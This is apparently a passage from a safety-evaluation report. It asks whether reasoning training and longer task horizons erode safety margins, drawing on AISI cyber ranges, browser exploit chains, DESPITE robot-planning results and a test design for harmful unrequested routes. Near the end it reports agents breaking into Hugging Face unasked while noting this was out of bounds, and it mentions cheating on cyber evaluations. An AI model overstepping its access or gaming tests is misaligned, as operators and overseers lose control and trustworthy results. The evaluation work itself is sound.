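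The order of training mattered. After practice on trees with one level, the model solved those trees, but its success rate still fell exponentially on deeper ones. This was because it had never had to back out of a fork after trying every branch. After further practice on trees with two levels, it could search much deeper trees with a success rate close to 100%. The researchers confirmed this in simulations with three branches per fork and up to four levels.

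The proof relies on generous assumptions. The environment labels every dead end, and the model can see its whole history and has enough moves to walk through the entire tree. Repeating a move ends the attempt, so the model gains nothing by doing it. The researchers also simplified the network and held parts of it fixed during the second stage. Few real tasks offer such favorable conditions, so the proof shows that rewards for results can be enough to teach search, but not how often they are enough in a large language model.

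Kim and colleagues found that the architecture is not necessarily an obstacle either. They showed theoretically that idealised transformers with a fixed number of layers can carry out several standard search strategies exactly, although the network must become wider as the search gets longer.

The method in the proof searches carefully but blindly, so it would still need 12.8 billion tries on average to open the eight-dial safe. But Yang and colleagues also considered trees where the goal lies on some branches more often than on others. When reaching the goal sooner brings a larger reward, the best strategy is to try the likelier branches first. Their simulated model learned to do this, so training can teach heuristics as well as careful search.

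### Whether training reaches new solutions

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing hundreds of attempts per problem and sometimes more than a thousand.

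The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the untrained models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. During another training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

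The untrained models' correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. From a set of school-level word problems, the researchers took the 25 hardest that one untrained model had answered correctly and read its reasoning. For 24 of them, at least one attempt was valid throughout. The researchers also found that distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend what the model could solve. A small model can therefore gain new search ability from a larger one even if its own reasoning training would not have produced it.

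The main counterexample is ProRL, a method for unusually long reasoning training that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. They claim that long training enables a model to solve some problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on individual questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. Four of them had also worked on ProRL.

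Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Some of these changes must be luck, because a model that solves a question once in a few thousand attempts can pass one test and fail the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. Training typically made the model more reliable. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, first-attempt success rose from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every puzzle when allowed 2,048 attempts.

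Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small. So training can make an answer likely enough to turn up within a given number of attempts, but strictly speaking it never makes an impossible answer possible.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for new skills in a task they had invented, which the model couldn't have seen before. They first taught a model functions that each change a string of letters in a particular way. They then rewarded it for predicting the result of applying two functions in a row. The model learned to handle pairs it hadn't practised and chains of more than two functions. Ordinary training to predict the next piece of text, using the same data, didn't produce this ability.

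Reasoning training on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them either. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they used tasks the starting model could already do well when given many attempts. That criticism is fair for some benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the 175 questions that ProRL lost.

### What the 2026 experiments add

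Abdulsalam and colleagues built a task in which a program can check every step. The model has to shrink a string to a single letter using rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". It must finish within 256 tokens, which is too few for the ordinary route on harder problems. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reasoning training that included neither level, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

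The trained model had learned shortcuts. Instead of turning "bae" into "bc" and then "a", it went straight from "bae" to "a". It found such shortcuts gradually and reused them, and about 12,500 steps into training it was using them more often than the original rules. A comparison model, trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then stalled. It copied whole solutions, including any invalid steps, whereas reasoning training also compared successful attempts with failed ones. Reasoning training showed a similar advantage in Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on problems about simplifying logic circuits.

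This is good evidence that training can build new procedures from old parts, but it doesn't show that the starting model had no chance of success. The model failed all 16,384 attempts at each level, spread over 16 problems, which is compatible with an average success rate of up to about one in 5,500. The easier problems probably made the training work, because the model could sometimes solve them and learn from those successes.

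Several other experiments suggest that a model needs such stepping stones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reasoning training on chains of three to five arithmetic problems helped a lot if earlier training had included solved chains of two. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could solve each problem separately. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without such examples. The difference may be that they began with pairs, which a model will sometimes get right by chance, while the chains of three to five may have produced too few successes to learn from.

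*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Reasoning training applied directly to chains of four string functions left accuracy below 3%. When the model first learned from worked examples of combined functions, accuracy reached 40% to 48%, and reasoning training then raised it to between 50% and 61%, depending on the functions used. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise reports that worked examples and reasoning training together help a model generalise to chains of different lengths.

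As of late 2026, the evidence supports both sides under different conditions. Training mostly makes known solutions more reliable when the training problems resemble those the model can already solve. It can produce new combinations when the tasks require combining skills and the model succeeds at some of the tasks early on. Developers have commercial reasons to train models under the latter conditions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills does not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. It recommends training agents on checkable tasks with many steps. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to a 4-billion-parameter model's training raised its accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%.

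### Why greater reliability is enough to erode the margin

Even if the pessimistic view is right and training won't reveal dangerous combinations that the model could never find before, it could still shrink the safety margin by making the model find others more often. If training raises the success rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success drops from three million to 300. The same increase makes monitoring less effective. If defenders catch one failure in twenty, the attacker's chance of succeeding before discovery rises from about one in 50,000 to about one in six.

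Training on the dangerous task itself would rarely produce such a jump. With a success rate of one in a million and 16 attempts per group, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success to learn from. The improvement is more likely to come from habits the model learns on ordinary tasks, such as keeping track of which branches it has yet to search.

The formula from Lu and colleagues shows how much such a habit can matter. With one target at depth 40, the chance of success is q³⁹, where *q* is the probability that the model remembers both branches at a fork:

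| Reliability at each fork (*q*) | Success per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 1.6% | about 180 |
| 0.95 | 14% | 21 |
| 0.99 | 68% | 3 |
| 0.999 | 96% | 1 |

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 looks modest in a test of single steps, but it makes the full search about 41 times as likely to succeed. The model could also search to a depth of about 410 before its success rate fell back to 1.6%, because cutting omissions to a tenth makes the reachable depth about ten times as great.

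The formula still assumes that the model can make as many moves as it needs, so the table applies only to searches where feedback or knowledge lets the model discard most branches early.

Evaluators can also use the results from Yue and colleagues to forecast what a later version of a model may do. If the current model solves a task once in several hundred attempts, a later version may solve it on the first attempt, as happened with graph colouring. This forecast is rough and tends to overestimate what present training methods achieve. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models' first-attempt scores were still more than 40 percentage points below the untrained model's score with 256 attempts. Training also makes a model lose some solutions, so if users can obtain both the trained and untrained versions, an evaluator should test both and count a success by either.

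### How fast the measured tasks are getting longer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It summarises the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

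In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the beginning of a faster trend.

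The test is almost too easy for the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because the models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit and the simple harness make the results comparable over time but also lower than the models could achieve.

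METR, a non-profit that measures AI autonomy, uses a similar method for software tasks. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon at 80% reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included. METR's tests have a similar problem, and in May 2026 it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

Neither institute measures search alone. The time an expert needs shows how long a task is, but not how many options there are at each step. A 12-hour task may be routine work with few choices, and a puzzle with billions of combinations may take ten minutes for an expert who knows a trick. A model can also extend its horizon without searching any better. If each step has a small independent chance of going wrong, halving that chance roughly doubles the length of task that the model completes 80% of the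 time. Better knowledge and memory have similar effects. The doubling times show how quickly models are improving at all of these together, which is useful when the harm in question requires the same mix of abilities.

### Putting an expiry date on a measurement

An evaluator can turn a doubling time into a rough expiry date:

time left = doubling time × log₂(steps needed ÷ steps reached)

Suppose a model can complete eight steps of a task and the harm requires 32. The number of steps it can complete has to double twice, to 16 and then to 32. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that takes about nine months. With the older doubling time of eight months, it takes 16 months. These periods start on the date of the test, so if the report comes out three months later, only about six months remain at the faster rate.

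The evaluator must also decide how often the model has to complete eight steps before eight counts as within its reach. If the model completes eight steps 80% of the time, and later steps are equally hard, it already completes 32 steps 41% of the time (0.8⁴). For a harm where one success is enough, a limit of eight steps would therefore understate what the model can already do. The threshold should be the highest success rate at which the safety case still holds. If that rate is one in a thousand, the evaluator should find the number of steps that the model completes once in a thousand attempts and start the calculation there.

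The calculation assumes that the number of steps a model can search grows as fast as its time horizon. That is plausible when slips and forgotten branches limit the model, but badly wrong for a search with no feedback. With twenty options at each step, going from 8 steps to 32 multiplies the number of combinations by 20²⁴, or about 104 doublings. If the number of tries a model could make doubled every 4.7 months, that would take about 41 years. An evaluator who can show that causing the harm requires such a search may use the 41-year figure, but a single reliable source of partial feedback would invalidate it.

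Progress may also be sudden. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small model's success rate on a set of programming problems jumped sharply about 200 steps into training. AISI warns that its curve isn't a forecast, and it got stronger results from a newer version of Mythos Preview with the same name as the one it had tested earlier. The test should therefore be repeated by the calculated date at the latest, and sooner if there is a new version of the model. Using the shortest doubling time that the evidence supports is also sensible, since the most recent models have beaten the average.

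If a deployed model never changes, claims about its search ability don't need an expiry date to allow for further reasoning training, though its harness may still improve. An expiry date matters for claims about a developer's next model or about "current models" in general. It also matters for claims about a model with public weights, because anyone with enough computing power can continue its training.

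### Where the gains come first

Reasoning training works best when a program can check the results, so the first gains tend to come in mathematics, programming and similar fields. Many cyber tasks can also be checked this way, since an attempted break-in either works or doesn't. A safety margin measured in one field may therefore disappear long before a similar margin in another, unless search skills transfer between fields.

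Some evidence suggests that skills learned in reasoning training carry over to new problems. Yuan and colleagues found that a model that had learned to combine skills in one task could also combine them in a different task without practice, provided it already knew the second task's separate skills. The shortcuts that Qwen3-4B learned for logic circuits also worked in one kind of problem that its training had never required. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training helped models solve problems with more numbers and with new arrangements of the calculation, though some deep, lopsided arrangements stayed difficult.

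Other experiments found much less transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one but almost always failed when a problem required two together. On problems that needed a new strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* found better transfer to combined tasks in programming, possibly because pieces of code fit together easily, while a mathematical proof may need a new idea to connect its parts. But its models' accuracy also stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

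All these experiments use tasks that a program can score, so they provide little evidence about whether gains from training spread to persuasion, strategy or laboratory work. Those fields lack an automatic check, which slows training and also makes progress hard to measure. Rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 show that models are getting better at exploring unfamiliar games, but developers don't publish enough about their training to show whether that skill came from training in other fields.

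Assuming that a field without automatic checks is safe from these gains would be risky, because developers can train against a simulator or another model's judgement, and many plans in such fields include software steps that a program can check. The best evidence is a rate of improvement measured in the field itself. An evaluator can give the same hidden problems to two or three successive models, have experts score the results without knowing which model produced them, and calculate the doubling time from those scores. Until that is done, AISI's figure for cyber tasks is a cautious substitute.

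## How to check the estimate on long simulated attacks

The corrections for repeated attempts, tools and training all rest on assumptions, and their errors can compound. For cyber attacks, an evaluator can check the final estimate by having the model attempt a whole attack in a cyber range, a simulated network closed off from real targets, and recording how far it gets.

It helps to write down a prediction first. If earlier tests suggest a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it should complete a 32-step attack in about 19% of runs. If it completes six runs out of ten, which would happen less than 1% of the time at that rate, the estimate was too low. The model may be recovering from its mistakes, or using routes the calculation left out. If it does much worse than predicted, it may be losing track of its work between steps.

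### Two simulated networks

AISI built two ranges that suit this purpose. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and requires seven steps. In both, the model starts with access to an undefended network, and AISI has planted a route to the goal.

In March 2026, AISI published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released over eighteen months. The best single run on the corporate range completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* followed in April, and in May AISI added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview:

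| Model | Average steps, corporate range | Full completions, corporate range | Full completions, industrial range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 with 10 million tokens | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 with 10 million tokens, 16 with 100 million | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 with 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | | 3 of 10 | None |
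| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, three completions in ten would mean the model gets each step right about 96% of the time, and six in ten would mean about 98%. With only ten runs each, though, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. Even ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

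The steps weren't equally hard, either. At a constant 96% per step, the first version of Mythos Preview would have averaged about 18 steps, but it averaged 22, so its failures came later than that model predicts. The later steps also take people longer. The 22 steps of the best run in the March study would take an expert about six of the estimated 14 hours, which leaves eight hours for the last ten steps. (AISI's later posts put the total at 20 hours, so these estimates are rough.)

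### What ten times as many tokens buys

The March study found that the number of steps completed rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million increased the steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Using more tokens takes money but no technical skill.

The slope of this curve gives a rough measure of how much searching the model had to do. With ten times as many tokens, Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps, so each further step multiplied the tokens it needed by about 1.5. A blind search with twenty options at each step would multiply them by twenty. The model must have been ruling out most wrong options quickly, either from what it already knew or from how the network responded. The factor of 1.5 probably still overstates the amount of search, because the later steps are longer and would use more tokens anyway.

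One model's curve poorly predicts how the next model will perform. At that slope, Opus 4.6 would have needed several hundred times as many tokens to complete all 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months after Opus 4.6, completed the whole range in three of its ten runs with the same 100 million tokens.

### How quickly the industrial range fell

In March, no model seemed close to completing the industrial range. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, although AISI noted that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. When GPT-5.5 was first tested on the ranges, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had yet completed the industrial one. On 14 May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding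 past earlier projections* (2026) reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed it in three out of ten runs.

The formula would have given a much later expiry date. Going from an average of 1.4 steps to seven takes 2.3 doublings, or about 11 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. Going from the best run's three steps to seven takes nearly six months. The range lasted about three months after the release of the newest model in the study. One likely reason is that a single obstacle can keep a model's score low, and a model that gets past it may then complete several steps at once. An evaluator who uses the formula on a short chain should therefore find out where the model gets stuck, start it just beyond that point, and see how much further it goes.

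The industrial range also shows why the number of steps is a poor measure of a safety margin, since the shorter attack was the harder one. Completing its seven steps in three runs out of ten corresponds to a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 96% for the same result over 32 steps.

### A range with no planted route

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. A defender of the margin could object that a planted route makes the search artificially easy, since the model knows or can guess that a solution exists. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has much stronger security than the earlier ranges. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to a summary relayed in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2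 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times:

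| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success rate rose from 0% to 100% between one model and its successor, so anyone who had measured only whole attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no intermediate score from which to predict the jump.

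The models received only the goal and had no human help. They formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this kind of original research in its earlier tests and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

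Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a real network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse and one of the network's usual protections, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. Nobody yet knows how often the models would succeed from outside the network, but AISI plans to correct the mistake in the next version.

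That mistake weakens the result as a measure of the models, but it also shows a problem with estimating the margin. AISI's review of the range missed the mistake, and counting the working routes from the design would have given zero when there was at least one. People who run real networks make such mistakes too, and they have less reason to look for them than an institute building a test.

### Five steps through a real cloud system

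AISI's engineers also spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the platform that AISI's researchers work on (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

The teams used three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the source code. This was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or described flaws that couldn't be exploited. Senior engineers spent so much time sorting through the reports that this method took the most work overall. In the second, the engineers built an automated test in which an agent probed the running system by itself. In the third, a security researcher guided the model, approved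 every action before it ran, and followed the best leads by hand.

The second and third methods both uncovered a weakness that let an ordinary user reach other users' work. Exploiting it required combining five independent steps. The engineers considered the route understandable but unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

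This is a fairly direct counterexample to the claim that models seldom find unusual combinations. The flaw was real, and nobody had planted it or known about it. Twenty options at each of five steps would give 3.2 million sequences, and trying them all at a penny each would cost £32,000. The model evidently didn't try them all. People helped by choosing the target, stating the goal and building the test, but any attacker with some skill could do the same for a system they had access to.

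### Flaws in web browsers

Web browsers are harder targets because large companies have spent years securing them and pay outsiders to report flaws. They are a natural test of the weak-search argument because an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through a browser's layers of protection.

In early 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working attacks. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two, which seemed to support the argument. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that a month later, Mythos Preview had turned Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so the two models' success rates can't be compared, but a safety case based on the Opus 4.6 result would have been out of date within weeks.

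ExploitBench, a test by the security firm Bugcrowd and academic collaborators, uses known flaws in Chrome's code engine and scores partial progress in five tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports that Mythos reached the top tier on 21 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. People occasionally gave Mythos hints. Each attack targeted a single flaw, so the results show progress on individual steps but not on combining them.

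The security start-up XBOW published a complete attack on Chrome in October 2026. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol helped build it in six days for about $40,000, and Google paid a $250,000 reward. XBOW estimates that without advanced models, four specialists might have needed six to nine months. According to ilSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI*, the agents worked on narrow problems while people chose the targets, interpreted the results and decided how to connect the pieces. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt also stressed how much human expertise the work required, according to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*. Because people did much of the combining, the case is weak evidence about the model's own combinatorial search, though it is strong evidence about what a skilled user and a model can find together.

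Two weeks later, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had combined flaws with little human intervention. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes attacks on five widely used products. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) says the Chrome attack linked four flaws. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, but there is some outside confirmation from Google, which assigned identifiers to 62 of the reported Chrome flaws and credited Claude in its release notes with helping on some of the fixes. The attacks varied in severity. The one on Windows could crash a machine but not take it over or steal data.

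*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian press account, describes the work by Epoch AI that comes closest to a controlled comparison. The researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, the browser's version number and access to code changes published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the security fixes and worked out attacks on the versions that lacked them. It succeeded on all six Firefox releases from mid-September to late October, at a cost of about $1,000, and each time it also rediscovered an unpublished flaw that Mozilla has since fixed. The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000 in spending.

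Each published fix pointed to a flaw, which spared the model most of the search. Similar clues weren't enough on Chrome, so there was a safety margin for that model in that setup. But XBOW and Anthropic had already got through Chrome's protections with other models, and XBOW spent less than half as much on model use.

These reports are also a biased sample, because companies publicise successful attacks more than failed ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is useful because it includes the failures. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so human difficulty labels may not predict which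 tasks are hard for a model.

### What defenders would change

The ranges have no human defenders, which is probably their most important difference from real networks. In the first two, a model also faces no penalty for setting off alarms, while Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines.

A model that learns from the network's responses also leaves failed attempts for defenders to notice. If an attack involves 200 failed actions and defenders have a 1% chance of noticing each one, the model will go unnoticed only about 13% of the time. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

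Monitoring therefore protects against the kind of search that models do well. However, this protection depends on defenders responding in time, not on the model's weakness. An attack that takes fifteen hours can begin on a Friday evening and finish before anyone reads the alerts. A safety case may count monitoring, but it should count it separately from the model's weakness, and the evaluator should test it with a real security team watching the range.

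The NCSC interprets the results similarly. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said that Zero Energy doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK companies' networks on their own.

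Developers' safeguards will not always provide the missing protection. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far on the corporate range as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

Success in a range can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. An evaluator should read the record of each successful run to see whether the model carried out the attack or exploited a fault in the test. A run should count if the model found an unintended route that would also exist in a real network, but not if it exploited the scoring.

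### How far the results refute the margin

The results refute the claim that a long or unusual combination of steps is protection in itself. Current models can complete 32-step attacks, find a five-step weakness that the system's owners had missed, and solve a network with no planted route. For computer intrusion, the number of steps and options alone no longer supports a claim of safety.

These attacks don't refute the safety margin for harms that give no feedback, because they all gave some. Intruders can usually tell when a step has worked, and they can test a browser attack on a private copy. Without any feedback, 32 steps with twenty options each would allow about 4 × 10⁴¹ sequences, too many for 100 million tokens to make a difference.

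But Zero Energy narrows the exception. Nobody gave the models a score or a list of steps, so they designed experiments that showed whether they were on the right track. A safety case therefore has to show both that a task provides no feedback and that the searcher can't create any. Well-designed encryption at full strength still seems to meet both conditions, and a plan that depends on a single human reaction that nobody can rehearse might too, but few steps in a computer intrusion do.

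An evaluator can test this by building two versions of the same range. In one, the model can see whether each step worked. In the other, right and wrong steps produce the same response until the end, and the model has no copy to practise on. If the model's success rate falls sharply in the second version, the lack of feedback provides a safety margin, and the evaluator can then check whether the actual target gives as little feedback. If the model still succeeds, it is relying on knowledge or has found a source of feedback that the evaluator overlooked.

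## How to tell whether agents find harmful routes nobody asked for

In most of the attacks described so far, someone had asked for an attack. An agent with an ordinary task may also do damage that nobody requested, because a harmful shortcut helps it finish. If this happens in one run in a thousand, two quite different things could explain the low rate:

rate of harm = chance of finding a harmful route × chance of taking it once found

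If an agent takes a harmful route in one run out of a thousand, it may have found such a route only in that run, or it may find one in every run and almost always leave it alone. Weak search explains the low rate only in the first case. In the second, the protection comes from the agent's tendency not to take harmful routes that it could take. Better search wouldn't remove that protection, but a different prompt might.

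### Comparing runs with and without the request

An evaluator can separate the two factors by running the same task in a simulated environment, with the same tools and budget, under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives | What the rate of harm measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested | An instruction to bring about the harmful result | Ability, when the agent is looking |
| Shown | The ordinary task, plus a description of the harmful route | Willingness, once the agent knows the route |
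| Ordinary | The ordinary task alone | Both together |
| Blocked | The ordinary task with its legitimate solution removed | Both together, under pressure |

Suppose the harm occurs in 60% of the requested runs, 10% of the shown runs and 2% of the ordinary runs. Dividing 2% by 10% suggests that the agent finds the route in about a fifth of its ordinary runs and usually doesn't take it. Attributing the 2% rate to weak search in a safety case would therefore be wrong. If the harm instead occurs in only 3% of the requested runs, weak search is the main obstacle and provides a safety margin in that setup.

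Each comparison can mislead. A model that refuses the request will look incapable, so the evaluator needs a version without safeguards or a harmless task with the same structure. The agent may take a description of the route as permission to use it, or as a warning against it. The agent's written reasoning helps, since an agent that considers a route and rejects it has found it, but reasoning that never mentions the route is little evidence that the agent missed it. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, where one measure of the model's reasoning about its grading covers only what it writes out.

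### Robot plans that work and do harm

An agent may also take a harmful route because it doesn't notice the harm. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks for robots. The prompt describes the surroundings, the possible actions and the goal, but not which actions are dangerous. A program then checks whether the model's plan reaches the goal and whether it triggers a danger.

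The supplement, *DESPITE*, includes a worked example in which a robot has to throw away a sharp knife. The unsafe plan takes four actions and has the robot grasp the blade. The safe plan takes five, because the robot first locates the handle.

The researchers tested 23 models in November 2025. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of tasks but produced dangerous plans for 28.3% (28.7% in one passage of the paper). These results come from 1,044 tasks that were hard for a panel of seven models, so the rate of dangerous plans is probably lower across the whole benchmark. Another model, tested on small samples of hard and easier tasks, produced dangerous plans for 30% of the hard tasks and 17% of the easier ones.

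To measure safety awareness separately from planning, the researchers let each action in a plan take effect even if the robot couldn't really have performed it at that point, and checked whether any danger followed. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Model | Plans that work | Plans that avoid danger, working or not | Plans that work and are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41% | under 0.5% |
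| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 52% | 46% | 33% |
| The same, with reasoning | 99% | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 72% | 28% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81% | 19% |

The smallest model rarely produced a dangerous plan that worked, because it planned poorly. It chose a dangerous action in 59% of its plans, but almost none of those plans would have reached the goal. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was only slightly better at avoiding danger, and it produced a dangerous working plan for a third of the tasks. Even for the small model, weak planning prevents harm only if something checks the whole plan before the robot moves. Otherwise, the robot may grasp the blade at step two before getting stuck at step three.

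Across 18 open models, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the share of plans that worked, but only 4.5 points to the share that avoided danger. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of plans that did both was close to the product of those two shares. Larger open models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. The table's last two models avoided danger more often than any open model, but the researchers couldn't tell why, because the developers publish too little about their training.

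Poor search can also keep a model from finding the safer plan, which typically takes one more action. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran without reasoning, about 61% of its dangerous plans worked, compared with 41% of those that avoided danger. With reasoning on, both figures rose to about 99%. Weak planning therefore made safe plans fail more often than dangerous ones. Part of the gap may come from the mix of tasks, since models recognise physical dangers more easily than breaches of privacy or social norms, but tasks with physical dangers need longer plans.

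In a further experiment, the researchers enlarged the search space by adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini still found working plans almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 23 percentage points.

Once nearly all of a model's plans reach the goal, though, poor search can't explain much of the remaining danger. A model that can find a five-step plan 99% of the time can usually find a sixth step if it recognizes the need for one. An evaluator could check this by stating the danger in the prompt. If the dangerous plans disappear, the model had failed to recognize the danger. If they persist, it either can't find the safe plan or doesn't prefer it.

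DESPITE provides little evidence about rare combinations of actions, because its harmful plans are often the obvious ones. In those plans, a single careless action is enough to cause harm, and the model can find it without an unusual search.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Unlike the robot planners, these agents wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was out of bounds.

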